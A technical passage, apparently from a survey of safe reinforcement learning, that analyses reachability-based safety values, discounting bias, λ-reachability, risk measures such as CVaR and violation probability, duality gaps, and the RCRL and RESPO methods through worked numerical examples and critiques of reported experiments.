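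The two accounts could both be right if they use different zero points, since discounting preserves the sign only when it shrinks margins towards the safety limit. In the earlier trajectory, the margin is −1 until a violation of +1 at step N. If we add 1 to every margin, discount inside the maximum and subtract 1 again, we get 2γ^N − 1. This equals the value from Fisac and colleagues' recursion, so it has the same 68-step limit at γ = 0.99. The survey lists results for the method on systems with up to three dimensions, using a known model and an adversarial disturbance.

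### Tests against a known boundary

El-Hajj and colleagues tested their version on a simulated car that has a constant speed and a limited turning rate and must avoid a circular obstacle. They trained a network by repeatedly sampling states, simulating each available control for a tenth of a second and fitting the network to the resulting targets. In their plots, the learned boundary between safe and unsafe states closely follows the boundary computed on a grid without discounting.

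Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provide numbers for a similar car. They compare three methods with a grid solution:

- FVI matches the description of El-Hajj and colleagues' method and uses a known model of the car.
- FISOR learns from 200,000 recorded transitions with a discounted update.
- Wang and Zhang's own method, MoViL, uses the same recordings but no discount factor in its safety estimate.

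MoViL starts with the set of states that satisfy the constraint. In each round it keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the current set, so after k rounds the system can stay safe for at least k more steps from any remaining state. A classifier learns this set from labels of 0 and 1, which do not shrink as the horizon grows.

The overlap in the table is the number of states that both the method and the grid solution classify as safe, divided by the number that at least one classifies as safe.

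| Method | Overlap with grid solution | Doomed states rated safe | Safe states rated doomed | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 |

Wang and Zhang argue that discounting inside the maximum leaves values so close to zero that small fitting errors can change whether a state is rated safe. FVI still rated fewer doomed states safe than MoViL did, and its overlap was only 0.27 percentage points lower. But this car task is an easy case for discounting. Given its turning circle, a doomed car hits the obstacle within about ten steps even if it steers as hard as it can. At γ = 0.95, ten steps of discounting reduce a violation to 60% of its size, which a network can still detect. MoViL's accuracy also levelled off after about ten rounds. A task where violations become unavoidable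 hundreds of steps in advance would test the argument properly.

FISOR rates some safe states as doomed, which is the opposite of the bias in Fisac and colleagues' recursion. Wang and Zhang attribute these errors to a zero threshold that does not exactly match the boundary of the feasible set. But neither form of discounting described above would produce such errors if the values were exact. The excess caution must come from another part of the method, perhaps from how it estimates the best available action from recorded ones.

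Two weaknesses of MoViL are that its labels contain no margin and that a state it wrongly removes cannot return in a later round. Such an error can spread to the states that lead to the removed one, much as an overestimate does in the undiscounted recursion. To limit this, MoViL keeps any recorded state in the set for as many rounds as the recording shows it staying safe.

### λ-reachability

Chen and colleagues keep the margin and reduce the discounting bias by looking further ahead in each update. Fisac and colleagues' recursion uses the present margin and the network's estimate for the next state. λ-reachability instead computes each target from a longer piece of a recorded trajectory:

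1. Choose a random number of steps n. After each step, the piece continues with probability λ, so its average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99.
2. Find the largest margin among the n states at the start of the piece.
3. With probability δ^n, compare this margin with the network's estimate for the state after them and keep the larger number. Otherwise ignore the estimate.

A violation within the first n steps enters the target undiscounted. Discounting applies only to the network's estimate, through the chance that the estimate is left out of the target.

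The exact update is a contraction with factor (1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ), the average of δ^n. At λ = δ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.50, so each round roughly halves the error bound instead of reducing it by 1%. Chen and colleagues also prove that the solution approaches the true worst-case value as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed.

If the margin is −1 until a violation at step N, where it is +1, the value at λ = δ = 0.99 is 2 × 0.99^N × (1 + 0.01N) − 1. This is positive up to 166 steps before the violation, compared with 68 for Fisac and colleagues' recursion at γ = 0.99. But the method needs long recordings. In practice, each piece of a recording ends after 200 steps, or earlier if the recording runs out, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the result.

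The method was tested on a simulated humanoid robot with 37 joints in three tasks: balancing on flat ground, balancing on rough ground and avoiding thrown balls. A control policy was trained first, then kept fixed while its safety value was learned. The table gives the share of doomed states that each method rated safe. The last column is for a network trained directly on the worst margin in the rest of each recording, which requires complete episodes.

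| Task | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 | Fisac and colleagues' recursion | Full recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.2% | 31.9% | 47.4% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground | 6.5% | 45.5% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| Thrown balls | 6.1% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 2.1% |

At λ = 0.99, warnings came early enough to cover an average of at least 98% of the time from the start of an episode to the failure. With Fisac and colleagues' recursion, they covered about 22%.

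The columns for λ = 0 and for Fisac and colleagues' recursion are almost the same because the two updates are nearly identical. Chen and colleagues' equation implies that λ = 0 corresponds to γ = δ, although they write that it corresponds to γ = 1. The value of δ was 0.99, which γ also reached by the end of training in the comparison method.

Discounting bias may explain only part of the gap. With a one-step target, information about a violation moves back about one step each time the network that supplies the next-state estimates catches up with the latest trained network. Chen and colleagues updated that network 200 times over 2,000 training steps, by 5% each time, which amounts to roughly ten full replacements. The one-step methods may not have had time to learn about violations further ahead. The gap still favours longer targets, but it does not show how well the one-step recursion would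 do after more training.

Chen and colleagues then applied values learned in simulation to recordings of a real humanoid robot. In the recordings with thrown balls, using λ = 0.99 misclassified 30.5% of doomed states as safe, compared with 72.2% for Fisac and colleagues' recursion. When people pushed the robot on flat ground, the rates were 20.3% and 45.2%, and λ = 0.5 gave a slightly lower rate of 18.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer targets need predictable motion, which noisy sensor readings from a real robot do not provide.

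The hardware comparison is less fair than the simulation comparison because the λ-reachability networks had extra training objectives, including a direct penalty for wrong safe or unsafe labels. Even the network trained on full recordings classified 23.2% of doomed states as safe in the ball task, up from 2.1% in simulation. That network uses no discounting, so most of the remaining error on the real robot probably comes from differences between simulation and hardware.

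## Random dynamics and random policies

The definition of V_h assumes a single trajectory from each state. If the environment or the policy involves chance, the largest margin along the trajectory, M, is a random quantity, and there are at least four ways to turn it into one number per state:

- The worst possible outcome is the smallest number that M has no chance of exceeding.
- The expected maximum is the average of M over all trajectories.
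- The violation probability is the chance that M is positive.
- The recursion value is what the safety recursion gives with an expectation inside it, V(s) = max{h(s), E[V(s')]}.

Two small examples show how much these can differ. In the first, h is 0.5 now and becomes +1 or −1 at the next step with equal probability. In the second, h is −1 now and has a 10% chance of becoming +1 at the next step, and otherwise stays at −1. Both episodes end after that step.

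| Quantity | Question it answers | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible outcome | How bad can it get? | 1 | 1 |
| Expected maximum | How bad is the worst moment on average? | 0.75 | −0.8 |
| Violation probability | How often is there any violation? | 100% | 10% |
| Recursion value | How high an expected margin can an observer get by choosing when to stop? | 0.5 | −0.8 |

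In the first example, the next margin averages zero, so the recursion gives max{0.5, 0} = 0.5. But half the trajectories reach 1 and the other half never exceed 0.5, so the expected maximum is 0.75. The violation probability is 100% because the agent is already in violation.

The second example matters more for safety. One run in ten violates the constraint, yet the expected maximum and the recursion value are both −0.8, which counts as safe. The clearance in the other nine runs offsets the violation, much as very safe answers offset harmful ones in Safe RLHF.

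This can also lead an agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose the agent in the second example could instead take a safe action that always leads to a margin of −0.5. The safe action never violates the constraint, but its value is −0.5, so an agent that minimises either average prefers the action with a 10% chance of failure.

Replacing h with its positive part, max{h, 0}, prevents safe outcomes from offsetting violations. Both averages in the second example become 0.1, and either average can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. However, as with any hinge cost, the value no longer measures clearance.

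Judging a state by its worst possible outcome accounts for every possible violation, but it is often too strict to be useful. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, even extremely strong gusts have some tiny probability, so almost every state is unsafe by this measure. Ganai and colleagues (2023) call this definition of safety too conservative and impractical for random environments. The adversarial approach avoids the problem by bounding the disturbance. For a fixed policy, its value equals the worst possible outcome if the disturbance can take every value within those bounds at each step.

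### An observer who can stop the clock

The recursion value V(s) is the highest expected margin that any stopping rule can achieve from s, which safety engineers would not normally ask for. Suppose an observer watches the trajectory, may stop it at any step, and then receives the current margin h as a score. Stopping now gives h(s), and waiting gives E[V(s')] on average. The best expected score is the larger of the two, which is the recursion. This type of problem is known as optimal stopping.

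The expected maximum is the expected score of an observer who sees the whole trajectory before picking its worst moment. No stopping rule can score higher than this observer on any trajectory, so the recursion value never exceeds the expected maximum. In the first example, the ordinary observer must decide whether to take 0.5 before knowing if the margin will rise to 1.

A positive recursion value therefore means that a violation is possible, because some stopping rule has a positive expected margin, but a negative value does not settle whether one is possible. Discounting has the same one-sided effect, and a method that discounts in a random environment has both limitations.

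### Inside or outside the maximum

Some methods average after taking the maximum instead of before:

V(s) = E[ max{h(s), V(s')} ].

In the first example, this gives 0.75, which is the expected maximum. The two match only because the episode has a single random step left. Suppose we insert a state with margin 0.2 between the present state, whose margin is 0.5, and the coin toss. Working backwards, the outside version gives (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 for the inserted state and max{0.5, 0.6} = 0.6 for the first. The inside version gives 0.2 for the inserted state and 0.5 for the first. The true expected maximum is still 0.75, because the inserted state's margin is below the 0.5 already reached.

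Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, explain the shortfall with Jensen's inequality. For a random quantity X and a constant c, the average of max{X, c} is at least max{E[X], c}. The outside version avoids this error for the next step but makes it again at every later one, because V(s') has already averaged over everything that follows s'. The three values are therefore always in the same order:

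recursion with the expectation inside ≤ recursion with the expectation outside ≤ expected maximum.

The literature does not always distinguish the expectation of a maximum from a maximum with the expectation inside it. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes its value as the expected maximum of discounted rewards, but its update puts the expectation inside the maximum. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* also puts the expectation inside, but it reverses the sign, so the maximum becomes a minimum, and it derives its training objective from optimal stopping.

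An algorithm may also learn a different value from the one its paper defines. With one sampled next state per update, the estimate settles at the average of the targets max{h(s), V(s')}, which is the outside version. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues define their value with the expectation over next states inside the maximum, but their training target uses a single sampled next state. The convergence proof in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* assumes an unbiased estimate of the inside version, which one sampled next state does not generally provide.

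Mukhopadhyay and colleagues average over the policy's random actions outside the maximum, so their value also depends on whether the randomness comes from the environment or the policy. In the first example, the undiscounted value is 0.5 if the coin toss is part of the environment. It is 0.75 if the policy uses the coin toss to choose between two actions with deterministic results, even though the trajectories and their probabilities are the same.

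### The violation probability

For one choice of margin, all these versions agree. Let I(s) be the indicator cost. Its largest value along a trajectory is 1 if there is any violation and 0 if there is none, so the expectation of that value is the violation probability, φ(s). Ganai and colleagues prove that

φ(s) = max{ I(s), E[φ(s')] }.

If s is in violation, the probability is 1, and so is the right-hand side, since φ never exceeds 1. If s is not in violation, the right-hand side is the maximum of 0 and the average violation probability of the next states. That average is never negative, so φ(s) equals it. In both cases, taking the expectation inside or outside the maximum gives the same result, so a target based on one sampled next state is correct on average. In the second example, φ is max{0, 0.1} = 0.1.

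Like the deterministic recursion, this one has false solutions, always including φ = 1 everywhere, so Ganai and colleagues train with the target max{I(s), γφ(s')}. The exact discounted solution is the expected value of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until the first violation and runs without a violation count as zero. It is still positive exactly where a violation is possible, but it no longer equals the probability of a violation. At γ = 0.99, a state from which the first violation is certain to occur in exactly 100 steps has a value of 0.37.

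The undiscounted probability can fail to distinguish safer policies from riskier ones on long missions. If each step carries a 0.01% risk of a first violation, the probability of at least one violation is 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 100% over an endless trajectory. Every policy with a constant, nonzero risk per step has that same 100% probability over an endless trajectory, however small the risk. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about 1%, which is the probability of a violation before a random ending that comes after 100 steps on average. A designer who wants a meaningful probability has to choose a time horizon, either directly or through γ.

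Like the indicator cost, the violation probability also ignores severity.

### Adding the running maximum to the state

To compute the expected maximum exactly, an algorithm must remember the worst margin so far. Let m be this running maximum, including the present state. The expected final maximum satisfies

J(s, m) = E[ J(s', max{m, h(s')}) ],

and equals m when the episode ends. Zhang and colleagues use this construction. In the example with the inserted state, m stays at 0.5 until the coin toss and then ends at 1 or 0.5, so J is 0.75, as it should be. The maximum is now part of the way the state changes, and the value itself is a plain average.

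The best action can depend on m as well as on s. Suppose an agent must choose between a guaranteed margin of 0.6 and an even gamble between 1 and 0. If its worst margin so far is 0, the expected maximum is 0.6 for the guaranteed option and 0.5 for the gamble, so the gamble is better. If its worst margin so far is 0.5, a result of 0 leaves the maximum at 0.5. The gamble's expected maximum rises to 0.75, so the guaranteed option, still at 0.6, is better. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot choose correctly in both cases.

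*To the Max* (2024) studies the mirror-image problem of maximising the largest reward in an episode. It shows that the deterministic recursion can produce wrong policies even in a simple random environment. With an added variable that carries information between time steps, the update is a contraction and an agent can learn the value from sampled transitions, as it would an ordinary value function. The variable adds a dimension to the state, which takes a lot of computation on a grid but is usually manageable for a neural network.

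Tracking the maximum cost so far does not solve the problem described earlier, that smaller violations don't affect the objective. Zhang and colleagues find that this problem can keep an agent from ever finishing its task. A robot that has crossed a patch of ground with cost 5 can circle over patches with cost 3 forever, because none of them raises the maximum. They prevent this with a time limit, and they rank objectives in strict order, so that a sum such as travel time can be used to choose between policies with the same expected maximum.

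### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk at level α, or CVaR_α, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α shrinks to zero. For the largest margin M in the second example, CVaR_α is −0.8 at α = 1, −0.6 at α = 0.5, 0 at α = 0.2, and +1 at α = 0.1 or below.

Requiring CVaR_α(M) ≤ 0 keeps the violation probability below α, because otherwise the worst fraction α of runs would all be violations and have a positive average. Unlike a limit on the probability alone, this constraint also accounts for severity. If the 10% of bad runs in the second example had a violation of 5 instead of 1, the violation probability would not change, but CVaR at α = 0.2 would rise from 0 to 2.

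*Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) defines a safe set by limiting the CVaR of the worst violation in a trajectory. If the margin is the violation indicator and α = 1, this CVaR is the probability of violation, so the usual probabilistic safe set is a special case.

An earlier approach limited the CVaR at each time step separately, which is weaker than limiting the CVaR of the maximum over the run. Suppose 10% of ten-step runs contain one violation, equally likely at any step, with a margin of +1, and the margin is −1 at every other step. Each step is in violation in 1% of runs. At α = 0.1, the CVaR at each step is −0.8, while the CVaR of the maximum is +1.

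*On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) points out that no recursion on the original state alone can compute this quantity, and adds the running maximum to the state. *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021) does the same for trajectories without a fixed end. The calculation relies on a standard formula,

CVaR_α(M) = min over z of { z + E[max{M − z, 0}]/α }.

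For a fixed z, randomness enters the formula only through the average amount by which M exceeds z, and a recursion on (s, m) can minimise that average over policies. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) explains that this turns one hard problem into a family of ordinary ones, one for each z. In the second example with α = 0.2, the best z is −1, and the formula gives −1 + 0.2/0.2 = 0, as before.

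*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) avoids the extra variable by using a cautious approximation. It replaces the CVaR with a scaled expectation that is at least as large, and the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Both replacements overstate the risk, so the method may reject safe states but does not accept states whose risk exceeds the limit.

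Many reinforcement learning methods apply CVaR to the discounted sum of costs instead. Kim and Oh (2022) note in *TRC* that two policies with the same mean cost either both meet a limit on the average or both violate it, even if their spreads differ. They assume that the total cost is normally distributed, so its CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.75 at α = 0.1. With a mean of 5, a policy with a standard deviation of 1 then has a CVaR of 6.8, and one with a standard deviation of 4 has a CVaR of 12.

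The normal approximation makes training practical, but it can be very inaccurate when violations are rare and severe. In an earlier example, one run in twenty had a cost of 100 and the rest had none. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 21.8, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 50 at α = 0.05. The true value is 100. Kim and Oh report that their method satisfied its CVaR constraints in every navigation experiment, in simulation and in a test of transfer to a wheeled robot. Those results do not establish how well the method would work when harm is concentrated in a few runs.

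A sum needs an extra state variable for the same reason that a maximum does. Sootla and colleagues cite earlier work by Bäuerle and Ott showing that the policy with the best CVaR must depend on the cost accumulated so far. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, add this cost to the state and penalise only the runs that exceed the cost limit. The problem is unconstrained if the penalty is zero, while an infinite penalty requires every run to stay within the limit. Between these extremes, variants of the penalty correspond to limits on the average cost, the probability of exceeding the cost limit or the average excess.

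In one of their examples, two routes have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier penalizes cost on all three routes, so it must exceed 2.5 before the third becomes the best. If only the two routes over the limit are penalized for their cost, a multiplier above 1 is enough. But the result that links penalties to average excess cost only shows that each penalty matches some limit, so a designer still has to search for the penalty that matches the limit they want.

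### Reaching a goal with a required probability

A constraint can also set a minimum probability of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu et al., 2026) requires an agent to keep its total cost as low as possible while reaching a target, without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. The worst-case constraint corresponds to p = 1. A lower p allows some failures and, unlike CVaR, doesn't limit how bad they are.

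Their safety value combines a maximum with a minimum:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), γE[V(s')] } }.

After rescaling, h is +1 in unsafe states and −1 elsewhere, and ℓ is −1 in the target and positive elsewhere. Pan and colleagues prove that when V(s) is negative, the success probability is at least −V(s). The expectation inside the recursion helps here, because the two kinds of ending have fixed values and their average reflects how likely each one is.

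The bound can be far below the true probability for two reasons. The first is discounting. An agent that is certain to reach the target in T steps has a value of −γ^T, so at γ = 0.99 the bound falls below 0.5 if the target is more than 68 steps away. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of γ^T over successful runs. They acknowledge that the result is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound.

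The second reason is that failures count as +1 instead of zero, which the correction does not address. Suppose the next step leads to the target with probability 0.8 and to an unsafe state otherwise. Then V = 0.99 × (−0.8 + 0.2) = −0.594, and the corrected estimate is 0.6, not 0.8. In this one-step case, an estimate of 0.5 requires a true success probability of 0.75. This may partly explain why their trained agents usually exceed the required probability. They attribute the excess to how they combine the cost and success updates.

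A simpler recursion, with a value of 1 in the target, 0 in unsafe states and γE[V(s')] elsewhere, would give 0.792 here. But the agent gets no signal until it first reaches the target. Pan and colleagues let ℓ vary outside the target, which provides a signal earlier. With p = 0.5 and 10% noise on the actions, agents trained with the simpler recursion reached the target in 32% of runs on a simulated hopping robot and 44% on a running one. Agents trained with the max-min recursion, which gives a less accurate bound, reached it in 94% and 80% of runs.

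The threshold p had to be moderate. On the hopping robot, agents trained with p = 0 barely moved, since standing still incurs almost no cost. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, and values of 0.8 or more raised the cost sharply for little further gain in success rate.

Pan and colleagues also found Sauté RL and CPPO, which limits the CVaR of the total cost, far too conservative on these tasks. The comparison puts both methods at a disadvantage because their cost limit was the average cost of Pan and colleagues' own method, but Sauté RL applies the limit to every run and CPPO to the worst runs. When a policy's cost varies from run to run, some runs must exceed its average.

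### A duality gap, and where it comes from

The duality gap is zero for discounted sums, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give a two-state example in which a limit on the peak cost leaves a gap. At each step, the agent can end the episode, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the limit on the expected peak cost is 0.4.

They consider policies that stop with the same probability q at every step. Solving the Bellman equation gives a reward of (8 − 4q)/(0.1 + 0.9q). The peak cost is 0.5 if the agent continues at least once and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − q)/2, and their recursion gives the same value here. The limit requires q to be at least 0.2. A higher q lowers the reward, so q = 0.2 is best, with a reward of 25.7.

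The Lagrangian subtracts a price ν for each unit of expected peak cost above 0.4. For a fixed ν, the best policy is always one of the two extremes:

- Never stopping gives 80 − 0.1ν.
- Stopping at once gives 4 + 0.4ν.

The larger of the two is lowest at ν = 152, where both equal 64.8. The multiplier method therefore gives an upper bound of 64.8 on a problem whose best reward is 25.7. (Mukhopadhyay and colleagues minimise negative reward, so their figures are −25.7 and −64.8. The Lagrangian in their proof has a sign slip that leads to ν = −152, which is not allowed, but correcting the sign leaves the value of −64.8 unchanged.)

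The table compares the peak with the discounted sum of the same costs, which works out as 0.5(1 − q)/(0.1 + 0.9q).

| Chance of stopping per step | Reward | Discounted cost | Expected peak cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 25.7 | 1.43 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards lie on a straight line, 4 + 15.2 × cost, when plotted against discounted cost, but on a curve when plotted against the expected peak. The line joining the curve's endpoints has a slope of 152 and reaches 64.8 at a peak of 0.4. The curve lies far below this line, and the gap is the vertical distance between them.

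Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute the gap to the peak constraint no longer being convex in the occupancy measure. A calculation not in their paper suggests a narrower explanation. Suppose the agent randomises only once, at the start, stopping immediately with probability 20% and otherwise continuing forever. Its expected reward is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 80 = 64.8, and its expected peak cost is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This policy meets the limit and attains the upper bound, so the gap in the example comes from considering only stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities every time the agent is in a given state.

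A stationary policy that stops with probability 2.4% at each step has the same occupancy measure as this one, and so the same reward and discounted cost. But it almost always incurs the cost at least once, so its expected peak is 0.49, not 0.4. The peaks can differ because the occupancy measure records how often the cost occurs, but not how the occurrences are divided among runs. An agent with the running maximum in its state could follow the better policy by stopping with probability 20% while the maximum is zero and never stopping afterwards.

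Randomising at the start works because both the reward and the expected peak are averages over runs. It does not help when the limit applies to the worst possible outcome. Suppose h is the cost minus 0.4, so stopping has a margin of −0.4 and continuing has one of +0.1. If no run may violate the constraint, the agent must stop at once and gets a reward of 4. The Lagrangian bound is still 64.8, because the negative margin adds 0.4ν to the reward for stopping.

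Using the positive part of h removes that bonus. The bound becomes the larger of 4 and 80 − 0.1ν, so it equals the true optimum of 4 once ν reaches 760.

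## Training for reward under a worst-case constraint

An agent trained only to minimise V_h becomes as cautious as possible. The driver who starts 30 metres from the line at 20 m/s brakes at once and stops 5 metres short of it, even if the destination is only 1 metre short of the line. The constraint V_h ≤ 0 is looser and would let the driver coast for up to a quarter of a second before braking. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent has to take the safest action only at the boundary of the feasible set. Further inside, it can pursue reward.

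A small example helps to compare the ways of doing this. A robot must pick one of three routes, and nothing involves chance.

| Route | Total reward | Worst-case value V_h |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +1 |
| B | 8 | −0.5 |
| C | 3 | −4 |

An agent that minimises V_h takes route C, and one that maximises reward takes route A. The best route that never violates the constraint is B.

### One multiplier per state

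Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), which Yu and colleagues published in 2022, trains the policy to maximise the reward value V(s) subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0 when the starting state is inside the viability kernel. A violation is certain from any starting state outside the kernel, so there RCRL trains the policy only to minimise V_h(s).

This is a statewise constraint, so clearance from one starting state cannot offset a violation from another. If training episodes can start anywhere in the kernel, any policy that meets the constraint has the whole kernel as its feasible set. But the kernel is unknown at first, so covering it requires starting some episodes outside it. That is easy in simulation, but a real vehicle would have to start some drives in states where a crash is certain.

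Separate constraints need separate Lagrange multipliers. RCRL gives each state its own multiplier λ(s) and trains the policy to minimise

E[ −V(s) + λ(s) V_h(s) ]

over the starting states. Meanwhile, λ(s) rises where V_h(s) is positive and falls where it is negative.

With the multipliers, the algorithm also does not need the kernel in advance. For the car 20 metres from the line, V_h is at least 5 under every policy, so with a step size of 0.1 its multiplier keeps rising by at least 0.5 per update. Reward matters less and less there, until the policy in effect only minimises V_h, as the objective requires. From 30 metres, the multiplier rises while the driver brakes too late and falls once the driver brakes in time. Yu and colleagues cap the multipliers to keep them finite, and prove that the solution approaches that of the original problem as the cap grows.

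A neural network outputs λ(s), because most tasks have too many states to list. Training repeats five steps:

1. Take an action and record the reward, the margin and the next state.
2. Move the reward estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s', a').
3. Update the safety estimate Q_h(s, a) with Fisac and colleagues' discounted recursion.
4. Adjust the policy to lower −Q + λQ_h.
5. Adjust the multiplier network to raise λQ_h.

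The two estimates must learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multipliers slowest, so that the slower parts stay nearly constant while the faster ones adjust. In one experiment, the policy changed at every fourth update and the multipliers at every twelfth.

With suitable step sizes, the policy converges to a local optimum with probability 1. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, smooth functions, and a policy that meets the constraint from every starting state in the kernel. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all of these assumptions, since they use continuous states and a limited number of updates. The discounting in step 3 can also make a state look safe when a violation is already unavoidable.

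Another weakness of the multiplier is that subtracting λV_h from the reward favors clearance beyond what the constraint requires. In the example, reward minus λV_h is 12 − λ for route A, 8 + 0.5λ for B and 3 + 4λ for C. Route A is best while λ is below 1.8 and C is best above that, so B is not the best route at any λ. With a step size of 0.5, λ rises from 0 to 2 while the robot takes A four times. The robot then takes C once, which returns λ to 0, and the cycle repeats. The average V_h is zero, but the robot violates the constraint in four rounds out of five.

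This is a duality gap. Penalising only the positive part of V_h would remove the gap in this example, because B is then the best choice once λ exceeds 4. The convergence proof assumes that the policy can change smoothly, so it does not cover a choice among three fixed routes. A robot with a continuous range of routes may do better.

### Testing RCRL

The first experiment used a double integrator, a point that moves along a line and can accelerate at up to 0.5 in either direction. Its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. Stopping from speed v takes v² units of distance, so a point moving right at speed 2 must start braking at least 4 units before the edge. By area, the kernel covers about 42% of the states that satisfy the constraint. In Yu and colleagues' plot, the learned feasible set closely matches the one a grid solver found. A planner based on a control barrier function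 had a smaller set.

In the second experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle of radius 1 while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5. The circle's centre is at height 1, so two-thirds of the circle lies outside the permitted band. A good policy follows the circle where it can and stays within the band elsewhere. RCRL's competitors were:

- a Lagrangian method with a limit on the discounted indicator cost;
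- a fixed penalty added to the reward;
- a control barrier function;
- a safety index, a hand-designed score that must fall whenever it is positive.

All five methods used the same learning algorithm, with five runs each. The test episodes started at rest from four points where hovering is safe, and the safety score was the share of time steps in violation. RCRL learned a policy with no violations that tracked the circle closely within the band. The Lagrangian method and the fixed penalty earned more reward but violated the constraint. The barrier method's policy also had no violations but mostly flew horizontally.

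The settings almost entirely determined the results of two of these comparisons. The fixed-penalty method subtracted 0.5h from the reward, while a height error of e reduced it by 10e². When the target is at the top of the circle, at height 2, the best height for that combined reward is 1.975 if we ignore momentum, so even a perfectly trained agent would leave the band. The barrier method allowed the quadrotor to approach a limit at no more than 0.1 times its remaining clearance per unit of time. Clearance is never more than 0.5, so the approach speed was at most 0.05, which explains the horizontal flight. A larger penalty or a looser barrier would have made the comparisons more informative.

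Yu and colleagues do not state the budget for the Lagrangian method, the important competitor here. If the budget was positive, the method was allowed some violations. However, the scoring did not favour RCRL, because the share of steps in violation is an undiscounted cumulative cost, which is closer to what the Lagrangian method was trained to limit.

The last experiments used Safety Gym, where a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot had to reach goals without touching obstacles. The agents received 76 or 112 numbers, mostly lidar readings, instead of the exact state. This version of RCRL trained its safety estimate directly on the largest margin in the rest of each recorded episode, which avoids the discount bias. It had the lowest violation rates and earned similar or better rewards than its competitors. Yu and colleagues give these results as training curves, without a table of final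 scores.

### RESPO, a hybrid of the two measures

Ganai and colleagues introduced Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO) in 2023 to address the weak learning signal and poor recovery that they criticised in V_h. RESPO uses the violation probability, a worst-case quantity, to decide how much weight to give reward when training the policy. It measures the harm from violations with the cumulative cost V_c.

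Let p(s) estimate the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from state s. RESPO trains the policy to minimise

E[ (1 − p(s)) × (−V(s) + λV_c(s)) + p(s) × V_c(s) ].

If p = 0, this is an ordinary Lagrangian with a budget of zero. If p = 1, reward disappears and the policy only minimises its total violations, which encourages it to return to safety. For values of p between these, dividing the objective by 1 − p shows that one unit of cost counts as much as λ + p/(1 − p) units of reward. With λ = 5, this weight is 5 at p = 0, 6 at p = 0.5, 14 at p = 0.9 and 104 at p = 0.99. RESPO therefore needs only one multiplier. As in RCRL, the weight grows without limit in states where a violation becomes certain, but in RESPO the growth comes from a probability between 0 and 1 instead of an unbounded network output.

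The training steps resemble RCRL's, with an extra update for the violation probability p(s) that uses its discounted recursion. Discounting weakens the switch to recovery. At γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur in 100 steps adds less than 0.6 to the weight on the safety penalty relative to reward.

Another difficulty is that p should describe the safest policy, but the data come from the current one. Ganai and colleagues handle this by learning p more slowly than the policy but faster than λ. As λ grows, the current policy approaches the safest one, and p comes to describe the safest policy. They prove that the method converges to a local optimum with probability 1, under conditions much like those for RCRL.

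The speeds matter in practice too. Making p learn ten times faster or slower roughly halved the reward, and a hundredfold change brought it close to zero. The theory also requires a high cap on λ. With rewards of up to 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and 1,000-step episodes, Ganai and colleagues derive a cap of more than 2 million, even if the smallest cost difference is 1 and every transition is deterministic. This cap is sufficient, but training may work with a much lower one.

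The experiments compared RESPO with seven other safety methods on six simulated tasks, with five runs per method. In runs with a cumulative-cost budget, the budget was positive. The results are again plotted as curves, so the table can only describe them in words.

| Task | RESPO | Lagrangian with a cost budget | RCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching goals | highest reward of the safety methods, moderate violations | less reward, violations at the budget | low reward, few violations |
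| Point robot pressing buttons | high reward, few violations | less reward, violations at the budget | slightly more reward, over three times RESPO's violations |
| Drone flying in a circle | high reward, almost no violations | highest reward, violations near the budget | low reward, few violations |
| Ball with a speed limit | high reward, almost no violations | very low reward | high reward, many violations |
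| Two-legged runner | highest reward of the safety methods, no violations | violations well below the budget | high reward, many violations |
| Robot arm | moderate reward, second-fewest violations | fairly high reward, violations near the budget | high reward, many violations |

Where the Lagrangian method ended up at its budget, it worked as designed, so its extra violations compared with RESPO reflect the choice of budget as much as the method. Ganai and colleagues also ran a fairer test, with the budget set to zero. Violations became rare, but reward fell almost to zero.

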